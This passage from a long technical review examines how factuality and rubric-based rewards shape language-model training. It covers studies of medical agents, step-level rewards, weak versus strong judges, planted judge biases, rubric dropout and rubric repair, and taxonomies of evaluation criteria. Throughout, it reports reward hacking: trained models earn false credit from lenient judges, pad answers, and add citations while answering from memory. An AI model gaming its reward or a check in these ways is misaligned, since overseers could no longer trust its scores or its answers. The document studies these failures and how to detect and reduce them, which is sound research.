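| Precision, detail (0.1), preference | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

Every version of the reward raised precision by at least 22 points. A developer who looked only at precision would have chosen the model whose answers GPT-4o judged worst. They did poorly because the model had added correct but general statements that didn't address the question.

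Rewarding precision alone increased the number of supported claims here, whereas the all-or-nothing reward in *From Refuse to Richness* made answers shorter. This fits the earlier two-answer example, in which $S/(T+1)$ favoured the longer answer and the all-or-nothing rule favoured the shorter one. But the two studies used different models, prompts and preliminary training, so the reward may not explain the difference. The extra 1 in the denominator also has very little effect once an answer has dozens of claims.

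### Rewarding only the correct answer

A reward can also affect a quality that isn't part of its definition. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions by searching guidelines, a database of drugs and diseases, and research abstracts. The model must support its answer with a short evidence summary that cites the retrieved passages.

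After supervised training, they continued with either a reward for correct answers only or one that also checked the evidence. The evidence score, $r_{\text{faith}}$, is the average degree to which the cited passages support the claims. If any claim falls below a threshold or has no citation, the score is −0.5 instead. The full reward is

$$R = r_{\text{acc}} \cdot \mathbb{1}[r_{\text{faith}} > 0] + 0.2\,r_{\text{valid}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{faith}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{concise}}$$

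Here $r_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct answer, $r_{\text{valid}}$ rewards relevant searches and $r_{\text{concise}}$ penalises large numbers of searches. The factor after $r_{\text{acc}}$ is a gate, so a correct answer gets no accuracy reward unless every claim passes the evidence check.

| | Supervised training only | Correct answers only | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (%) | 69.6 | 74.6 | 75.1 |
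| Claims without a supporting citation (%) | 16.5 | 31.8 | 4.7 |
| Match with physicians' evidence lists (F1) | 65.1 | 58.7 | 82.6 |
| Composite quality score (0–5) | 3.42 | 3.65 | 4.38 |
| Factual support, one part of the composite (0–5) | 3.25 | 2.82 | 4.55 |

Training on correct answers alone raised accuracy by five points but almost doubled the share of claims without a supporting citation. The composite score still rose because it averages five qualities, and the gains in correctness, relevance and consistency were larger than the declines in factual support and restraint in claims.

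Chen, Zhang and Cai call the second row of the table a "fabrication rate", but it includes true statements with no citation, so 31.8% isn't the share of invented facts. The measure closely matches the rule in the full reward, so the fall to 4.7% partly reflects how well the model learned that rule. The comparison with physicians' evidence lists is a better sign of wider improvement, since the reward never used those lists.

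Another test checked whether the models relied on the passages they retrieved, by replacing each passage with one retrieved for a different question. Accuracy fell by 5.2 points for the model trained only on correct answers and by 16.6 points for the one trained with the full reward. The first model was evidently answering largely from memory and adding citations.

Most of the improvement came from including an evidence check at all. Without any evidence terms, 28.5% of claims lacked a supporting citation. Adding the check as a separate term, without the gate, reduced this to 12.8%, and the gate reduced it to 4.7%.

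This gate succeeded, although Wang and colleagues warn that strict gates suppress useful content. Search may explain the difference. The medical agent can search for more evidence when a claim lacks support, but a model that can't search has to drop the claim or risk failing the check.

### Rewarding each step of the reasoning

*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) moved the check from the answer to the reasoning. Its method, FaithRL, trains small models to answer questions about a supplied passage. If the answer is wrong, all of the reasoning receives −1. If the answer is right, each sentence of the reasoning receives 1 when the passage supports it and −1 when it does not, with penalties for repetition.

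Despite the name, this is source faithfulness applied to reasoning, so it doesn't test whether the reasoning reflects what produced the answer. In the earlier example with a planted hint, the trace that showed the sum from the leaflet but didn't mention the professor would get full marks.

Even before any training, measured faithfulness depended heavily on whether the answer or the reasoning trace was judged. On one dataset, the passage supported 67.4% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's answers, but only 6% of its reasoning traces were free of unsupported sentences. A criterion such as "the response is faithful" could refer to either the answer or the trace.

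The next table gives the percentage of answers that the passage supports, followed by an accuracy score based on overlap with the correct answer. The reinforcement-learning figures are averages over five runs.

| Model | Before training | Reward for the answer only | FaithRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2, 44.9 | 77.3, 38.7 | 79.8, 62.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.3, 60.2 | 80.0, 63.7 | 83.5, 65.1 |
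| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1, 69.3 | 81.8, 69.9 | 91.5, 73.7 |

Rewarding only the answer made Qwen3-1.7B's answers less faithful and left its accuracy almost unchanged, which resembles the result in *MedAgent-R1*. The same reward made the DeepSeek model's answers more faithful, but unsupported statements in that model's reasoning became more common during training.

FaithRL did best on both measures for all three models, but the step rewards weren't the main reason for its gains in faithfulness. The method also cuts off the reasoning at the first unsupported sentence and has the model continue from there, which gives the algorithm pairs of traces with the same beginning and different continuations. When Nie and colleagues removed this resampling from the DeepSeek run, the share of faithful answers fell from 79.8% to 67.2%, barely above the untrained model and well below the model trained on answers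 only. The definition of a supported sentence was the same in both runs, so the difference came from which responses the algorithm could compare.

### Five factuality methods on one model

Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately with five published methods and tested the resulting models on the same questions. The methods were FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FactGRPO (their name for Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' method) and FAITH, which rewards short answers according to an estimate of what the model knows. Each method kept its own preliminary training and data.

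| Method | TruthfulQA: correct (%) | Biographies: claims per answer | Biographies: precision (%) | General factual prompts: precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 41.6 | 27.6 | 35.1 | 61.8 |
| FLAME | 42.4 | 23.5 | 33.8 | 62.1 |
| FactAlign | 43.5 | 27.1 | 34.3 | 59.8 |
| KnowRL | 40.3 | 29.8 | 28.1 | 58.2 |
| FactGRPO | 23.1 | 25.4 | 34.2 | 62.4 |
| FAITH | 17.0 | 0.6 | 37.4 | 10.1 |

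None of the gains in the table is statistically significant. Two became significant after the researchers removed claims irrelevant to the prompt. One was the gain in FAITH's precision on biographies, an artifact of its extremely short answers. The other was a 0.017 rise in FactGRPO's $F_1@K$ on biographies, which loses significance if $K$ changes from 20 to 23.

The rewards did not cause the large losses, which appeared before the rewards came into use. FAITH's biographies shrank from an average of 274 words to three during supervised training on short answers, and stayed at three words afterwards. FactGRPO had already fallen to 23.6% on TruthfulQA after its supervised stage. Across the methods tested, the later reward stage changed short-answer accuracy by at most 0.7 points and long-answer precision by less than three points.

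The five rewards barely changed the models, so the benchmark is a weak test of the rewards. In a separate experiment, Amatya and colleagues compared the rewards more directly by using all five to score responses from the untrained model and from every trained model except FAITH. FLAME's reward scored the untrained model's responses above FLAME's own. KnowRL's and FAITH's rewards both scored FLAME's responses above the untrained model's, but no benchmark did. FactGRPO's reward scored FactGRPO's responses highest only because all the others failed its format check.

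These disagreements show that the rewards aren't interchangeable measures of factuality. But much of the disagreement comes from format and length, and the study doesn't isolate how much comes from different definitions of a supported or correct claim.

The retraining doesn't refute the original FactGRPO result. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues updated all of the model's weights over roughly 3,700 steps, while the retraining updated only an adapter, a small set of added weights, for 400 steps. Biography precision rose from 25.9% to 47.1% in the original and from 35.8% to 36.9% in the retraining.

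The short run can't explain the whole gap, because supervised training alone raised biography precision to 36.5% in the original study but left it almost unchanged in the common benchmark. The adapter or differences in the evaluation may have contributed. Amatya and colleagues also trained each method only once, so they can't say how much the results vary by chance.

### Changing the measurement after training

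Definitions also affect how large a gain from training appears. Amatya and colleagues audited their own metrics by changing the evaluation while keeping the responses the same.

| Change in the evaluation | Effect |
|---|---|
| Count only claims relevant to the prompt | Precision falls by 4–7 points on biographies and 11–15 on general prompts, for methods with long answers |
| Check biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search | The untrained model's precision falls from 35.1% to 14.0% |
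| Raise $K$ from 5 to 29 for biographies | The untrained model's $F_1@K$ falls from 0.442 to 0.331 |
| Replace GPT-4o as the judge of short answers | Up to a third of TruthfulQA labels change |

Each of these changes moves scores more than most of the training did. Switching the verifier's reference from web search to Wikipedia also changed the ranking. FLAME and FactGRPO scored slightly below the untrained model with web search but above it with Wikipedia, where FactGRPO's lead was significant. The Wikipedia articles supported only about two-fifths of the claims that web search supported, so most of the drop in scores under Wikipedia reflects what the articles leave out.

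The automatic labels also contain errors that don't come from the choice of definition. Two authors checked 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, the metric was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. The relevance filter was correct on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so the true effect of excluding irrelevant claims is probably smaller than the table shows.

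### The same reward with another judge or other settings

Changing the judge had a modest effect in *MedAgent-R1*. Chen, Zhang and Cai trained the full system with each of three models as the judge of whether passages supported claims. Scores for matching the physicians' evidence lists ranged from 79.5 to 82.6, compared with 58.7 for the reward without an evidence check. All three judges answered the same narrow question about a claim and its cited passage, which left little room for different readings.

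The choice of judge can matter more in other settings. In preliminary runs, Wang and colleagues got worse results with a Gemini Flash model as the judge than with GPT-OSS-120B, which was stricter about whether the reference supported a claim. They give no figures and didn't investigate this systematically.

Training settings had the largest effect. Amatya and colleagues ran KnowRL, whose reward gives credit for declining to answer, in its original setup with different training settings. The table shows how often the model declined at the start and end of training.

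| Settings | First fifth of training (%) | Final fifth (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary supervised training, learning rate from the paper | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| No preliminary training, learning rate from the paper | 7.2 | 96.8 |
| Preliminary training, learning rate from the released code (ten times higher) | 0.9 | 98.4 |

The released code also used a smaller adapter, so the last row doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rate. Even so, the same rule for scoring abstention produced one model that almost never declined to answer and others that almost always did.

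The model that kept answering had an average total reward of about −0.64, although declining would have earned +1 on the correctness term alone. It probably didn't learn to decline because GRPO can reinforce only responses that the model produces, and with a refusal rate of 0.2%, most groups contained no refusal to compare with the wrong answers.

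## How training exploits loosely stated criteria

When a judge accepts "see the leaflet for side effects" as a warning about stomach bleeding, the mistake has little effect on a benchmark average. Suppose one of 16 responses contains that phrase, the other 15 give no warning, and all 16 meet the rest of the ibuprofen rubric. The mistake raises one score from 0.8 to 1.0 and the average by 0.0125. But if the same 16 responses form a group in GRPO, the response with the phrase gets an advantage of +3.87 and each of the others gets −0.26. The update makes the phrase more common in later groups.

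Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) draw the same contrast in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*. They write that imperfect grading "merely adds noise" to an evaluation, but that any systematic error becomes an incentive in training. This understates the problem for evaluation, since a consistent error can bias a benchmark as well. But training, unlike evaluation, also pushes the model toward new responses that fit the error.

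Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define reward hacking formally. They write the judge's score as

$$J = r + B + \epsilon$$

where $r$ is the true quality of the response, $B$ is credit from the judge's biases and $\epsilon$ is random error. A policy is hacking the reward when the average of $B$ rises during training while the average of $r$ stays level or falls. Nobody can observe $r$ directly, so researchers compare the training judge with a stronger one, or plant a bias of known size.

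### The same rubrics with a weak and a strong judge

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues took the first approach in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts from RubricHub, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. The rubrics, grading instructions and training settings were the same in both runs. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also graded the responses but did not influence training.

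Their main measure, the exploitation rate, covers only criteria that the policy has just learned to satisfy in the training judge's view. At checkpoint $t$, let $N = 1$ if the training judge credits a criterion that it did not credit 25 steps earlier, and let $Q = 1$ if all three panel models reject it. With weights $w$, and sums over every criterion of 300 test prompts, the rate is

$$E(t) = \frac{\sum w\,N\,Q}{\sum w\,N}$$

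For example, the judge might newly credit a response with the dose (weight 5) and the bleeding warning (weight 2). If the panel accepts the dose but unanimously rejects the warning, the rate is 2/7, or 29%.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | 39% → 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
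| Exploitation rate, science | 63% → 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the newly credited weight was for content that no panel model could find in the response, up from about 39% at the start. This share also rose by about 25 points for 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies.

The exploitation rate can rise because the policy earns more false credit or because it has fewer real improvements left to make. The panel's scores suggest that real progress stopped. In the medical run with the weak judge, they rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's scores kept rising. On HealthBench, which neither judge graded, the policy trained with the weak judge also peaked, reaching 0.293 at step 200, and then lost a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge ended at 0.316.

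The figures for the strong judge are less certain. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the graders with medical and science experts on a separate set of responses. GPT-OSS-120B and the panel's members each scored roughly 80 out of 100 for agreement with the experts, while GPT-4o-mini scored about 75. Some of the 15–28% may therefore be the panel's mistakes. Each configuration also had only one training run.

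### Three kinds of false credit

Across the four runs, the panel unanimously rejected 53,447 newly credited criteria. GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence explanation of each error, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three types. The table illustrates each type using the criterion "Warns about stomach bleeding and attributes the warning to the leaflet."

| Type of error | Share of cases | Response wrongly accepted | Reason it should fail |
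|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound criterion is enough | 36.0% | "Ibuprofen can cause stomach bleeding." | It doesn't mention the leaflet |
| Implied content counts as stated | 34.6% | "The leaflet tells people who have had an ulcer to ask a doctor first." | The judge has to infer the danger of bleeding |
| A matching topic counts as a precise claim | 29.4% | "The leaflet lists side effects that affect the stomach." | It doesn't say which side effects |

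The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same for both judges and changed little during training. The even split between the types is less informative because the types overlap. The second type includes responses that make the main claim but omit a required reason, and these responses could equally count as meeting part of a compound criterion.

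Most of these cases are probably judges' mistakes rather than differences in definition, because the grading instructions already required every judge to pass a criterion with several parts only if the response met every part. The measure also leaves out criteria on which the judges disagreed, which are the most likely to be ambiguous. A study of ambiguity would need to count those criteria separately.

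Whether a judge has made a mistake still depends on the written rule. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, a judge who accepts part of a claim or a matching topic as sufficient is making an error. The written rules allow this in two other cases: DeepRubric's citation reward gives full credit when a source supports "most information" in a claim, and one of DR Tulu's evaluations accepts a source whose title merely looks relevant.

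### Closing the gaps in one criterion

A stricter version of the example criterion would be:

> (a) The response states that ibuprofen can cause stomach bleeding. Mentioning other stomach problems, or advising the patient to ask a doctor, is not enough.
>
> (b) The response names the leaflet as the source of this warning, and the leaflet contains that warning.
>
> The response earns the points only if it meets both (a) and (b).

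Separate verdicts on (a) and (b) make it harder for the judge to overlook one part, and a program can apply the last line by multiplying the two verdicts. Without that line, the policy could earn points for the easier half alone. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) recommends criteria that test "the smallest meaningful unit", which may be larger than the smallest possible unit. The second sentence of (a) excludes the implied warning and the matching topic.

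Small words can also change what a criterion requires. Mahmoud and colleagues' grading instructions make an exception for lists that follow "such as", "for example" or "including", where one item is enough. Under that rule, a response could pass "warns about serious side effects, including stomach bleeding" without mentioning bleeding.

For criteria with a checkable value, such as a dose, Yu and colleagues use one model to extract the value from the response and a program to compare it with the correct one. The extracting model isn't given the correct value, so it can't fill in a dose that the response only implies. In their tests on questions about images, this reduced false credit for bad responses. It would not help with a warning that can be worded in many ways.

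The new version could also be too strict. A judge might fail "the leaflet says ibuprofen can make you vomit blood", although a patient would understand the danger. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train on rewritten criteria, so we can only predict that a rewrite like this one would help.

### When the rubric leaves a failure out

In the medical run with the strong judge, Mahmoud and colleagues also found that the panel preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts when it graded with the rubrics. But when it graded without them, it preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4%. The table gives the panel's average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

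| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The weighting of the rubrics probably explains this. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that forbid something or require the judge to verify correctness carried 8.6%, and this second group includes the criteria closest to "contains no hallucinations". During training, the share of criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% in the first group and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% in the second. Responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims.

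The "rubric-free" ratings also depend on definitions. The panel's instructions named the qualities in the table, described the scale for each, and put special emphasis on false claims. The second finding is therefore a conflict between two sets of criteria, one of which gives much more weight to errors and padding. On HealthBench, where criteria that forbid something carry 22.5% of the weight, the overall rating fell by only 0.24. The small drop fits this explanation, but HealthBench differs in other ways too.

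### Ambiguous, missing and wrong criteria

An ambiguous criterion names a quality but can be read in more than one way. For example, "Contains no hallucinations" leaves unclear whether the true sentence on 1969 counts as a hallucination. A criterion is missing if nothing in the rubric covers the quality. The ibuprofen rubric has no item on length, so a response that adds five pages of true but irrelevant facts can earn full marks if the judge uses the factual rule.

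A developer can check whether a rubric is missing a criterion by imagining a judge who applies every item exactly as intended. If a bad response would still score well, a criterion is missing; otherwise, the wording is ambiguous or the judge made a mistake. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) also separates "Missing Criteria" from "Subjective" wording in its list of rubric defects.

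A clearly stated criterion can also be wrong. *ImpossibleRubrics* describes a task that requires a single definite probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, using only documents that report no prevention trials. A model-written rubric gave full credit for "0.0%" on the grounds that no trials meant zero probability. An answer written to exploit the rubric scored 100, while an honest answer explaining that the documents give no such figure scored 36. The rubric required faithfulness to the evidence but treated missing evidence as evidence of no effect, and a better judge would have applied this rule more consistently.

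### Adding the missing criterion

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adding missing criteria to the rubric helps, using the same base model and medical prompts. One run added two criteria to every rubric. The first required every part of the response to be necessary, and the second required that "every claim is correct and supported", which combines both senses of hallucination. In another run, a judge decided whether each sentence was necessary and correct, and the share of sentences that were both was combined with the ordinary rubric score in an $F_1$. The last two columns show how often GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model's responses to the untrained model's.

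| Reward | Average length (characters) | RubricHub medical test (%) | HealthBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rubric score | 9,195 | 3.1 | 7.1 |
| Two criteria added, judged on the whole response | 8,457 | 4.3 | 18.5 |
| Necessity and correctness judged by sentence | 4,312 | 44.0 | 63.4 |
| The same, with a better test of necessity | 3,533 | 68.0 | 74.1 |

The second and third rewards use the same two names, necessity and correctness, but differ in the unit the judge examines and in how the verdicts enter the reward. Those differences mattered far more than adding the criteria did, probably because almost every long response contains some unnecessary or false sentence, so a verdict on the whole response rarely distinguishes the responses in a group. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the unit from that of the $F_1$, which stops a high rubric score from making up for poor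 sentences.

The way a reward combines criteria can also lead to hacking, even when their wording stays the same. Under a weighted sum, a medical response can leave out urgent advice and make up the points with easy reminders. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics with this kind of reward. The model's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The researchers then grouped the training criteria, without rewording them, so that a response earned a group's points only if it met every criterion in the group. This recovered about a third of the lost points.

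The full method adds a "failure clause" to each group, such as one that withholds the group's points if the response delays urgent care. These clauses supply some of the missing criteria. The score on the physicians' criteria reached 36.8, still well below the untrained model's.

The same study shows how to look for such gaps before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Under the plain sum, naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, and recommending a needless high-risk test raised it by 0.3. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A developer could likewise add the 1969 sentence to a set of answers and check whether it affects the reward as intended.

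### CHERRL: planting a known bias

Ordinary judges have many biases, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting or when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues built CHERRL, a test environment where the reward is an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detects a chosen feature. The four features were particular words, a blessing, self-praise and a fixed format. The team trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on an instruction-following dataset and on HealthBench. They dated the start of hacking by looking for a widening gap between the scores with and without the bonus, and for the spread of the feature among high-scoring responses.

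Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. Wang and colleagues compared the starting step with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps: the odds of the rewarded feature among successful responses, divided by its odds among unsuccessful ones. Across the six runs, hacking generally started earlier when the ratio was higher, which they explain by saying that ordinary training also reinforces a feature that tends to come with good answers. On the instruction dataset, hacking started at step 116 when the bonus was for particular words (ratio 1.09), at step 301 when it was for a fixed format (0.86) and at step 478 when it was for self-praise (0.53).

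A planted bias could greatly lower the model's score. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

If the same pattern holds for loose criteria, training is most likely to exploit loopholes that resemble good work. Responses that cite the leaflet are probably better on average than those that don't, so a judge that accepts any citation may be exploited sooner than one that rewards an odd phrase. CHERRL doesn't test this, because its biases are bonuses deliberately added outside the rubric, and it doesn't change how the criteria are defined. Those bonuses are also probably larger than most accidental biases.

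### Rubric Dropout: hiding criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy that also leaves the criteria's wording unchanged. At each training step, the method drops a new random share of a prompt's criteria from the reward but keeps at least three. All responses in a group are scored on the same remaining criteria. A policy therefore cannot rely on one easy criterion, such as "well organized", at every step.

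GPT-4o-mini judged Qwen3-8B's responses during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked its responses to other benchmarks every 20 steps. Without dropout, Claude's score for the medical model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%. In the table, "false credit" is the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini passed and Claude rejected.

| | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
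|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine: Claude's score, steps 400–600 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine: Claude's best score at any step | 31.2 | 30.9 | 31.5 |
| Medicine: false credit | 40.4 | 38.9 | 37.2 |
| Science: Claude's score, steps 400–600 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science: Claude's best score at any step | 67.5 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| Science: false credit | 37.3 | 29.8 | 29.5 |

Dropout slowed the decline but hardly raised the peak. Dropping 60% of the criteria made the medical result slightly worse than using no dropout. The largest gain among the smaller models was 5.3 points. Dropping near-duplicate criteria together helped further at every model size.

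Stopping training at the peak would have given higher scores in both subjects than dropout did late in training. But that requires knowing when the peak occurs, and the stronger judge costs about 20 times as much as the training judge. As a cheaper signal, Mahmoud and colleagues have the policy write answers when given the rubric, then measure how much less likely those answers are under the policy without the rubric. In all four of their runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

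The mathematics of dropout shows why it doesn't repair definitions. Let $u$ be a response's weighted score minus the group's average, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If each criterion has a probability $f$ of being dropped, then

$$\mathbb{E}[u_{\text{dropout}}] = (1-f)\,u_{\text{full}}$$

On average, dropout shrinks every response's lead or deficit by the same factor, so a response that benefits from a bad definition still leads. Dropout adds noise, most of all for responses whose lead depends on a single criterion. The judge reads the remaining criteria the same way as before, and even with half of them dropped, more than a third of all criteria in the medical test received false credit. The three-item ibuprofen rubric wouldn't change, because dropout always keeps at least three criteria.

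### Repairing the rubric before training

*RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes the criteria themselves. One model writes a response designed to earn full marks despite a serious flaw. If the judge gives it full marks and another model confirms the flaw, a third model revises the rubric. The cycle repeats for up to seven rounds. Unlike the rewrites that aim only at agreement between judges, each revision must lower the score of the flawed response that prompted it.

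The repair procedure can handle both missing and ambiguous criteria. In one example, a rubric checks that a response names Paris as the capital of France but does not penalise it for also placing Paris in Asia, so the repair adds a check for that error. In another, a criterion requires a definition of convergence without specifying the correct one, so a wrong definition passes until the repair adds the right one.

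RubricArmor's rubrics picked the better of two responses 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that the same model wrote in one attempt. Training three small models on its rubrics for 2,000 prompts gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of writing rubrics. Rubrics for one benchmark grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria on average, which suggests that most of the improvement came from better wording rather than longer lists. The results don't show how much came from fixing ambiguous criteria and how much from adding missing ones.

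However, the model that confirms flaws applies its own definition of a flaw. If it classifies the 1969 sentence as harmless, no attack that uses the sentence will succeed, and the rubric will not address it. If it classifies any outside fact as a serious fault, the repaired rubric will forbid the sentence, even if the developer wanted to allow it. *ImpossibleRubrics* illustrates how much the results can depend on the checking model. Given the same 45 rubrics, answers and scores, three configurations of the checker classified 33.3%, 75.6% and 66.7% of the rubrics as exploited.

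## Whether shared definitions would make rewards transferable

A reward is transferable if the gains from training on it persist under another dataset, judge or rubric that is supposed to measure the same criterion. Suppose one team trains a model with a judge that fails the sentence about 1969, and a second team tests the model with a judge that passes it. Both teams call their criterion "no hallucinations", but much of the first team's gain may not show up in the second team's test. A shared definition would remove this cause of failure. Researchers who evaluate generated text have worked on shared definitions for years, and their experience suggests how much a shared definition could achieve.

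### Names without definitions

*Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 165 papers from 2000 to 2019 in which people assessed generated text. The papers contained 478 evaluations, each of a single quality. The quality had no definition in 279 evaluations and no name in 98. The evaluations that did name it used 204 different names, which the review sorted by meaning into 71 criteria.

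"Fluency" stood for 15 different criteria or combinations of criteria, including grammaticality and resemblance to human writing. (The printed list repeats one combination, so the true number may be 14.) "Accuracy", which is more relevant to factual rewards, had four meanings. Three concerned how well the output matched the input, and the fourth was whether readers could tell what a phrase referred to.

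Liang and Li (2021), in *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots*, found a similar pattern in 105 papers on chatbots, where nearly half of the evaluations of "fluency" measured grammaticality or naturalness. They proposed five standard criteria, while Howcroft and colleagues described their 71 criteria as only a first step towards a standard.

### QCET: standard names arranged by reference

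*Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) develops the 71 criteria into a taxonomy called QCET (Quality Criteria for Evaluation Taxonomy), which has 114 criteria drawn from 933 evaluations. A longer paper, *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025), lists 111.

The team grouped evaluations that measured the same thing and gave each group a name, usually the most common one. When the name a paper gave its measure, the definition and the question put to evaluators conflicted, the team grouped the evaluation by the question. In a rubric-based reward, the judge's prompt has the same role as that question.

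QCET first sorts criteria by frame of reference, meaning whether an evaluator judges the output on its own or against the input, a target answer or something outside the system. Further levels separate countable errors from general goodness, and form from content. The table places four definitions from earlier sections in this scheme.

| Definition used in rewards | Closest QCET criterion | A better system produces | Sentence about 1969 |
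|---|---|---|---|
| The source must support every claim | Absence of Additions | Less content that the input does not provide | Fails |
| The source must not contradict any claim | Consistency with Input | Fewer inconsistencies with the input | Passes |
| No claim may be false | Factual Truth | Fewer real-world untruths | Passes |
| Factual precision | Relative Factual Accuracy | Fewer untruths according to a given source | Unclear if the source omits it |

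"Hallucination" therefore has no single place in QCET. Attribution has no obvious place either, because none of the correctness criteria concerns citations. An evaluator could use Relative Factual Accuracy with the cited page as the source, but this wouldn't determine which claims need a citation. The nearest match for chain-of-thought faithfulness is a criterion about explanations that help users understand a system's behaviour. One evaluation listed under that criterion asked people whether the explanations were worth reading, so an invented justification could pass.

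The definitions also allow different scores. Suppose one answer has two claims, one of them false, and another has twenty, two of them false. Under a literal reading of Relative Factual Accuracy, the first ranks higher because it has fewer untruths. FActScore, which Belz and colleagues give as the example of that criterion, scores the first 0.5 and the second 0.9, so the second ranks higher.

Summaries also fit these definitions poorly. Absence of Additions applies only where Absence of Omissions also applies, typically when the output should contain everything in the input and nothing else, but a summary leaves things out on purpose. Yet Belz and colleagues apply Absence of Additions to short descriptions of holiday accommodation in their worked example, while rejecting Absence of Omissions because the descriptions cover only highlights.

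These gaps matter less for QCET's main purpose, establishing whether two evaluations are comparable. Belz and colleagues expect well-designed evaluations of the same criterion, on the same task and data, to usually agree on which of two systems is better. They treat the number of evaluators, the scale and similar details as part of experimental design. But a reward has to rank individual responses, and those details can change the ranking.

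### Sorting 7,418 criteria by name

Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) applied QCET on a much larger scale in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* They collected 7,418 differently worded criteria from papers published between 2020 and 2025 and had a language model assign each one to the taxonomy. On the first pass, at least 5,111 (69%) had no strong match. The team added six criteria, including one for appropriate refusals, and two catch-all categories, then reclassified the unmatched criteria. Two annotators who checked 155 of the assignments gave them average ratings of 4.45 and 4.81 out of 5.

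The model was given only each criterion's name, which is a serious limitation for criteria about truth. It put "faithfulness" and "instruction-following" under Consistency with Input, and "factual consistency" and "factuality" under Factual Truth. But summarization researchers usually use "factual consistency" to mean agreement with the source document, so many evaluations of "factual consistency" are probably in the wrong category. High ratings from annotators don't rule this out if the names alone looked like a good match.

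Researchers can therefore use QCET to show that two evaluations with the same name differ, but only if they read how each was carried out. Sorting evaluations by name would bring back the confusion the taxonomy was meant to remove.

### The unified definition of hallucination

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, first released in December 2025, propose a single template whose settings vary by task. A designer specifies three things:

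- the reference world $W$, which determines what is true, such as a document, a database or the state of a web page
- the view $V$, which is the part of that world the model can see
- the conflict policy $P$, which decides which source prevails when sources disagree

Let $C(y)$ be the claims in output $y$, written in response to input $x$. A function $T_{W,P}(x,c)$ labels each claim $c$ true, false or unknown, and

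$$y \text{ hallucinates} \iff T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false for some } c \in C(y)$$

In the paper's opening example, a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address and a user asks where he lives. The model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. This answer is a hallucination if the passage is the reference world, but not if the real world is.

The conflict policy helps with the misprinted ibuprofen leaflet, which earlier definitions handled badly. The next table applies the template to three possible responses. In the table, "pass" means no hallucination.

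| Reference world and policy | Repeats the misprinted dose | Corrects the dose | Adds the sentence about 1969 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leaflet alone | Pass | Hallucination | Pass (unknown) |
| The leaflet, treated as complete | Pass | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| The leaflet and outside records, with the records prevailing | Hallucination | Pass | Pass |

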